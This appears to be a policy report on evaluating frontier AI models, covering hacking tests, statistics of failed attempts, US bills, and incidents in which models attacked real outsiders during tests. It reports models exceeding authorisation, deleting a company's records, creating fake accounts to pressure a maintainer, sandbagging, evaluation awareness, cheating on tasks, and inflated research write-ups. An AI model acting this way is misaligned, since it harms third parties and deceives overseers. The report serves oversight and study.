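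Next, the testers turn the threat into tasks. They can't attack a real water company, so they build a copy of a typical network and ask the model to get from an office computer to the pumps. They may also test single steps, such as finding a flaw in the software that engineers use to log in from home. The tasks have to be new, because if a solution was in the model's training data, success may show only that the model can reproduce it.

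Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They try different prompts, give the model the tools a hacker would use, allow it more computing time and sometimes train it further. They should also use a version without safeguards if they can get one, because when a model refuses to attack the pumps, testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about its skill.

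The testers then need something to compare the result with. They can time experts on the same tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute does. They can also give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, which is closer to the situation of the gang in the threat model. A model might do badly alone and still help a novice greatly, or do well on tasks that any novice could manage with a search engine.

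Finally, somebody has to set the threshold, preferably before seeing the results, and that choice can decide whether a model is restricted. On the institute's simulated company network, for example, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps but completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A rule restricting models that average at least 24 steps would not have covered it, but a rule restricting models that complete the attack at least once in ten attempts would have. An agency worried about attackers who can keep trying should choose the second kind of rule.

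### Why failing a test proves so little

A success in a fair test, such as reaching the pumps, is solid evidence that the model can do the same under similar conditions. A failure shows only that this model didn't manage the task with the prompts, tools and time it was given. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and its true ability may be much higher.

Testers often cause the gap themselves. They may write a clumsy prompt, leave out a useful tool or stop too early, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it cut Mythos Preview off at 100 million tokens. A small team with a month also can't try as many approaches as the hundreds of millions of people who may later use a popular model, some of whom will be better at getting results from it than the testers were.

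Other abilities go unnoticed because nobody tests for them. Even a perfect test of hacking would not measure a system's abilities in biology, persuasion or AI research. People can guess a good deal about an ordinary professional's other skills from one of them. Someone who breaks into industrial control systems for a living, for example, can probably also write a decent memo. For a system with uneven capabilities, such guesses are unreliable and can either overestimate or underestimate its other abilities.

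A test result also goes out of date even when the model stays the same. Users connect it to new software, build programs that let several copies share a task, or find better ways to prompt it. If the weights are public, they can train it on the tasks it was bad at. Testers in June could allow for some of this with a safety margin, but they would have to guess how large to make it.

Lastly, a model may deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have learned in training that certain high scores lead to restrictions, or a developer might train it to look weak to regulators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined how well testers could detect this. One team prepared five models, training some to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Examining the models' answers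 failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one.

Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of the models that were holding back. But the training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers had deliberately made the sandbagging models underperform, so the experiment doesn't measure how often frontier models do it unprompted. It does show that a tester who only questions a model could miss sandbagging.

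This makes the kind of access important for the American programme. The NSA can't retrain a model it reaches only through a company's ordinary service, unless the company does the training for it or offers a way to do so. Training on correct demonstrations also requires somebody who can produce them, which is a problem for the most worrying abilities. If a model's hidden skill is well beyond that of the best human hackers, the testers may have nothing to show it. They could instead let it practise on tasks that a computer can grade, which should work for exploits but not for tasks such as military planning.

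Models that notice they are being tested complicate all of this, because they may behave differently in the test and in use.

### What a hundred failures rule out

Suppose testers let a model attack the water company 100 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − *p*)^100. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance of failing every attempt and looking harmless.

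To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the testers solve

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%. If the true rate were any higher, they would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. There is a handy approximation for this: after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

Three per cent is a small rate, but over a million similar attempts it would mean about 30,000 successes. That is the upper limit the result allows, not a forecast, and the real number could be zero. Testers can't tell which from a hundred failures. To show with the same confidence that a model succeeds less than once in a million attempts, they would need about three million failures in a row.

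Whether anyone will make a million attempts depends on the cost. At Mythos Preview's price of $25 per million input tokens, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost around $2,500 before any discounts. A million such attempts would cost $2.5 billion, which no gang can pay. For a short task that costs a few cents, such as checking one small program for a flaw, a million attempts would cost tens of thousands of dollars. An attacker with a single target needs only one success. At a success rate of 3%, a gang that could afford 100 attempts, as the testers could, would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

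The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which can make the upper limit too low. Suppose the 100 attempts were really ten tries at each of ten networks, and the model either always or never succeeds on a given network. Then the testers have made ten observations instead of 100, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 26% of such networks. They would learn more from varying the tasks than from repeating them.

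Any such limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, under similar conditions. If attackers have better prompts or the real networks are more poorly defended than the copies, the rate could exceed 3% without contradicting the result. A hundred failures to reach the pumps also set no limit on how well the model could help someone make a virus, which testers would have to assess separately with biological tasks.

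### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed test of how to attack a water company is partly a set of instructions for doing it. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them, because developers could train on the answers, deliberately or not, and the next model's high score would mean little. A published threshold might tempt a company to stop just below it. And an adversary that learns a particular model is exceptionally good at one kind of attack might try to steal that model.

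These reasons apply mainly to the tasks and to specific findings. They apply much less to the number of attempts, the computing budget, the kind of access the testers had and the domains they left out, all of which an outsider needs to know to judge a negative result. The UK AI Security Institute published such details for Mythos Preview without publishing a usable attack. Readers could tell from them that the model had failed the first industrial test before it reached the machinery. A classified summary that recorded only "failed" would have left this out.

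The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the tests independently. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

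This would let experts check classified tests without releasing them, and would probably catch many technical errors. But the centres are less independent of the government. Most of those the federation names work under Pentagon contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could tell the NSA that its prompts were poor, but might find it harder to say that the agency had ignored biology or was too eager to use a model itself. Publishing the methods would let people without such contracts raise these objections.

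Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyberthreats in federal systems could make those systems a target. A classified result also doesn't help a hospital or a small software company choose a model. CAISI's public reports used to give them some help, and the administration could resume the reports for models already on the market without revealing much that an attacker couldn't learn by using the product.

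In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November the administration had not explained how it would check that they complied. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in the autumn, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what would trigger the power to block a model, and so in how well they would cope with an ability that nobody has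 found.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the original version with four colleagues on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, calls it a national, risk-based framework. That version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

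Under this approach, the government acts once it has grounds to call a model dangerous. Those grounds could come from a bad test result, an accident or a warning from an employee. If none of these reveals a dangerous ability, the regulator has no grounds to act and the model goes on sale. The bill could limit the damage after the first incident if the developer can still switch the model off.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The government could then delay a model without first finding a danger. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though its order uses the word "voluntary". Requiring approval helps when test results are incomplete, because the regulator can ask for more tests while the model stays off the market. But the regulator must eventually approve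 some models, mostly on the basis of tests. A model approved because it failed at hacking a hundred times may still be able to hack. A rule tied to release also does little about a model used only inside the company, where it could break out of a test or help build its successor.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, has the most ways to deal with an unknown ability. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how staff use a model and notice things that formal tests weren't designed to detect. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Liability doesn't require anyone to have predicted the action, and it gives developers a financial reason to look for dangerous abilities before they cause harm. It works poorly for a catastrophe,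 since no company could pay for the damage. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This could slow unidentified abilities if they grow along with whatever the government measures, but in an uneven system they may not.

The weakness of the three bills is timing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time. The other two bills would need a working regulator before anyone could use their powers, and the government's existing testing centre has about 30 staff and no permanent director.

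## Models that broke into real systems during tests: judging restraint

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had also attacked outsiders' computers during hacking exercises, and UK AISI, Meta and Google soon disclosed cases of their own. Nobody had asked the models to attack these people and companies. The incidents are unusually good evidence about restraint because the models had both the skill and the opportunity to exceed what anyone had authorised.

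### What Anthropic's models did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

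All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, as testers usually do when they measure skill. The instructions described a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. However, a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

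- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. The model used login details leaked by one of them to enter that company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
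- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it had failed to abort its task.

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also thinks it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

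The best evidence for the new view comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies rated 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. It could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but rarely did while it had a task to finish.

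Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays without these signs and 88% with them, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

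The other models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that hinted the attack was unauthorised. The research model decided to stop, but it carried on in most replays, so it was less restrained than that decision suggests.

In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no aim beyond finishing the exercise. That is somewhat reassuring about the models' intentions, but Opus 4.7 still deleted a company's records.

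Earlier tests had not predicted any of this. In its launch report on Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better aligned than that of other developers' models, but noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. The company had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. An official who read the launch report in June would have had no reason to expect an attack on a public software repository.

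Other developers had similar cases. A testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American. NBC News reported in September that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

### The UK test and its replays

UK AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under permissive conditions to find out whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks. The institute had also turned off some safety filters, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that UK AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet.

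On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers. Investigators reviewed 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions.

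In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The attack failed, and the institute knows of no harm. But the fake accounts were meant to deceive a real person, so Anthropic's finding of no concealment in its own four cases doesn't apply to this run.

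UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up study of why the model did this. In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated.

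The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. Some made clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, that the internet was live and that the attack would affect real people. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it questions about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225 per model.

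Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 continuations that included all 16 clarifications. Telling it the truth about its target had no measurable effect on how often it attacked. By the same reasoning as for a model that fails a hundred times, 25 attacks out of 25 mean, at 95% confidence, that the true rate under those conditions was at least 89%. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

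Mythos 5's answers to questions did change. With about four clarifications, most of its answers described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person, and more clarifications made them do so more consistently.

Forbidding the attack outright worked much better than stating the facts had. When the researchers added a section with this ban, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is still a high rate of disobeying an order not to attack a stranger.

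Other models had the same gap to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

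Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 12% of its answers, it cited the year, 2026, as evidence, although that was the correct year. In 90%, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they did not have enough information about the training to confirm this.

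### What officials learn by asking

Asking a model about its limits mainly tests whether it can recognise a rule. In the fully clarified replays, Mythos 5 recognised the rule and broke it every time, so an official who relied on an interview would have approved the model that behaved worst.

The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question promised that its operators would not read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, it usually took back the admission, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases. UK AISI had seen something similar a week before its own incident, in a test of cheating on hacking tasks. All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every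 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Questioning a model still has some use, because a bad answer is a warning. If a model says that attacking an uninvolved programmer is acceptable, nobody should connect it to a live network. But a good answer should count for very little until testers have watched the model work for hours on a task it can finish only by breaking a rule.

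The length of a test matters because instructions lose their effect as it goes on. In replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an agency that states the limits once at the start of such a run can't assume they will still have much effect at the end.

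### Two readings of better behaviour

UK AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks were. Each challenge had an authorised target and a record of failed attempts. UK AISI then counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
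| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but they gave different reasons for holding back. In its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same attitude might have attacked. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because the model ran out of working space in 153 of its 200 runs.

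Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may attack less because Anthropic trained them to respect limits, or because they are better at noticing when testers are checking whether they do. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation.

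If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its attack rate could be much lower in tests than in ordinary work. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of all test runs, but suspects a test in 90% of the runs and never attacks in those. It then attacks in 10% of the runs it takes to be real. In ordinary work, where it has fewer reasons to suspect a test, its attack rate might be closer to 10% than to 1%. This resembles deliberate underperformance, except that the model hides bad conduct instead of skill.

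A model may instead decide that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is checking its conduct. It may then behave worse in a test than in real use, because it thinks nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 said similar things about real people, and OpenAI has found models treating real internal work as a simulation in 0.76% of traffic. UK AISI therefore advises testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that none of it is real. That seems right, since a model that attacks when it thinks it is in a simulation will do real damage if it is mistaken.

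Anthropic has some evidence for the more hopeful reading. Models given more training in good conduct did better on a test of biased reasoning that Anthropic had kept out of training. But such training might also teach a model what tests of conduct look like. In Anthropic's own recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5's rate was 1% in the British scenarios, so a single percentage is little help in judging a model's restraint without a description of the test.

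To distinguish between the two readings, testers could make scenarios realistic enough that a newer model suspects a test as rarely as Mythos 5 did, and see whether its attack rate stays low. They could also compare runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, although models don't always write their suspicions down. Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Tools that examine a model's internal workings can help find unspoken suspicion, but researchers are still unsure how far to trust them.

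Records of real use would probably be the most convincing evidence. If a newer model rarely oversteps during millions of ordinary tasks, including some where a shortcut would have helped, evaluation awareness becomes a poor explanation for its good test results. The institute argues that oversight should rely more on releasing models in stages and watching how they behave. But officials can't collect these records until they let people use the model.

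### What cheating on ordinary tasks shows

Officials who want a simpler comparison might use the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December by the security start-up Gray Swan. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary. For instance, one agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

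GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about how a model may behave when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic that gives this argument some support. In that study, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. An agency would need a very good reason to give network access to a model that cheats on half of its routine tasks.

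A low score is much weaker evidence, since some models have already looked better in general tests than they proved to be in security work. Mythos 5 did well in Anthropic's launch tests. GPT-6 Astra did best in OpenAI's own misconduct test, yet it attacked outsiders in almost a third of the British simulations. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra may be better, but somebody has to check that in a hacking exercise. Hacking tasks reward a model for getting past barriers, so it has to work out which ones to leave alone, and few office tasks require that.

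*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how often 22 models cheated on 23 hacking tasks. Explicit warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after being warned. Without a warning, the models appeared to pass 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Poor restraint can therefore make a model look like a better hacker than it is.

Gray Swan's scores might not hold for teams of agents either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that seldom cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. An agency that plans to run dozens of copies together would have to test them together.

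### Whether the tests were to blame

Many security specialists would put most of the blame on the testers. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected models to the internet by accident, and UK AISI had done so deliberately. Martin said "you just don't test without monitoring," and argued that nobody had been monitoring the models in any of these cases.

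The test conditions also partly excuse the models' behavior. Testers told the models to break into something, removed their safeguards and, in Anthropic's cases, gave them false information about the internet. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

But a restrained system would have stopped. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company and attacked it without checking whether it had permission. In the British replays, Mythos 5 had accurate information and still continued. Opus 5.5 started from the same point, with the same instructions, and didn't attack. Even if it held back partly because it had identified the scenario as a possible test, the set-up alone can't explain why one model attacked every time and another never did. The models attacked because they lacked restraint, and the testers' mistakes let those attacks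 reach real people.

Both problems need fixing, and testers can fix theirs sooner. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed up on both sets of incidents, and the company now requires outside partners to meet security standards before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The NSA and any new American regulator would need similar rules, because government tests of dangerous models can cause incidents as easily as company tests can.

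Whether Martin's remedy works depends on the kind of monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this sort of behaviour. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors therefore need to check a model's actions against an independent list of what it may access.

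Isolation is also impossible for some of the work governments most want these models to do. A defender using Mythos 5 to examine a hospital's live network, or an intelligence agency using it against a foreign network, has to connect it to real systems. The operator can block every address outside an approved list and remind the model of its limits often. But if the list contains a mistake, or the target shares equipment with somebody else, whether the model stops depends on its own restraint.

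## Tests of whether AI can improve AI: judging architectural insight

What officials learn about a model's hacking skill or restraint applies only to that model. Its developer will soon train another, and a model that is good at AI research can help build a better successor sooner. In February the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If AI doubled the pace of research and hacking skill improved twice as fast as a result, the doubling time would fall to about ten weeks, less than many agencies need to finish an assessment.

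Architectural insight is therefore the most important ability for an official to judge, because a model's weaknesses are reassuring only until its successor arrives. But the successor could improve unevenly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that improvement on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. Faster research would then improve the strong abilities and leave the weak ones roughly unchanged, which would still be a security concern if hacking were among the strong ones.

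### Engineering, judgement and invention

AI research requires several skills, and models are not equally good at them. Engineering means writing code, preparing data and keeping an experiment running across many chips. Judgement, which researchers often call research taste, means choosing which experiments are worth the computing time and noticing when an approach has failed. Invention means thinking of a better design or training method for later models.

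Most tests measure engineering, because a computer can grade it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that existing benchmarks largely ignore how researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. AI already does very well on tasks that a computer can grade. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar number of days.

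### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of invention built by Epoch AI. Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Epoch then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had to carry out the whole project, from the first idea to the analysis, with 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

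Epoch expressed the results as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing technique. For example, if the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new technique that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

Sol got 15% when scores are compared after similar training times. A generous assessment gives it 35%, but its technique made training much slower. Sol's gain also seems to have come from older methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

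The write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol made both projects look successful. Both described their mechanisms in detail but omitted that these did little or came from earlier work. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, some of which came out better by chance. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training) but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Claude Mythos Preview had sought lucky measurements in a similar way in Anthropic's own tests.

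Before Epoch finished, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Neither model matched the paper's result, even though they no longer had to invent the method. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. It had searched for "SDPO" in the code Epoch gave it, but its write-up credited no earlier work. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it didn't match the result either. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

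The test is severe because Epoch chose a technique that had already worked, whereas most of what researchers try fails. A human team starting from scratch with 3,000 chip-hours might well have missed it too. The test used only one technique, so there is little reason to expect the 15% result to hold for others. Owen and Bye think progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

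### Two rejected papers

Judgement is harder to test, because somebody has to decide whether the research was any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two teams' unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent, and had an author of each paper grade the result as a conference referee would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data going into a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and paid time on AI chips.

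The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and sent their drafts to automated reviewers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The graders nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the authors' own but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals from inside the model, found nothing useful, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called "a huge leap".

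Both agents could review their own drafts, and those reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human graders later made, along with minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing a better experiment, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unused. Mythos Preview similarly found software flaws easily but ranked them badly.

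Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them. One likely reason for the difference is that Epoch gave its models a score to beat, which they could inflate by repeating runs, while these agents had to satisfy a referee. An agency that sets an AI system a numerical research target should probably expect some of the behavior Epoch saw.

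Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures occurred again.

### Why agents win some contests and lose others

Agents do much better when somebody has already defined success. Kirgis and colleagues list earlier computer-scored tests in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model and improving the software that runs automated experiments.

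In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge ideas before anyone has tried them. They showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so even the best result is hard to tell from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

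These results are compatible because the tasks differ in how easily an agent can find out that an idea is bad. If a computer returns a score within minutes, an agent can try hundreds of mediocre ideas and keep the best, which takes little judgement. Speeding up the training of a small model is close to this case. Epoch's task also had a score, but each attempt required an expensive training run, so the models had to choose their attempts well, and they chose poorly. The agents that wrote papers had no reliable score at all.

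A company can also divide the work so that its researchers choose the questions and check the answers while agents do the engineering. Research may then go much faster even though no agent can complete a good project alone, so the failures in these tests are poor evidence that AI isn't speeding up AI research. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their progress comes from open-ended research and how much from raising scores on well-defined tasks. If most of it comes from raising scores, models already have most of the skills that matter.

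### Measuring the speed of research at Anthropic

The best evidence about actual research speed comes from METR, a research non-profit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

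METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one.

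Doubling the pace of progress takes a much bigger increase in researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute (*C*) multiplied by the efficiency of the methods (*M*), so their growth rates add up:

growth of capability = growth of *C* + growth of *M*.

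Suppose *C* and *M* each used to grow at 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. To reach a total of 4 while *C* still grows at 1, *M* has to grow at 3, so methods must improve three times as fast. Improving methods takes experiments, which need both computing power and labour. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate with the same computing power therefore takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

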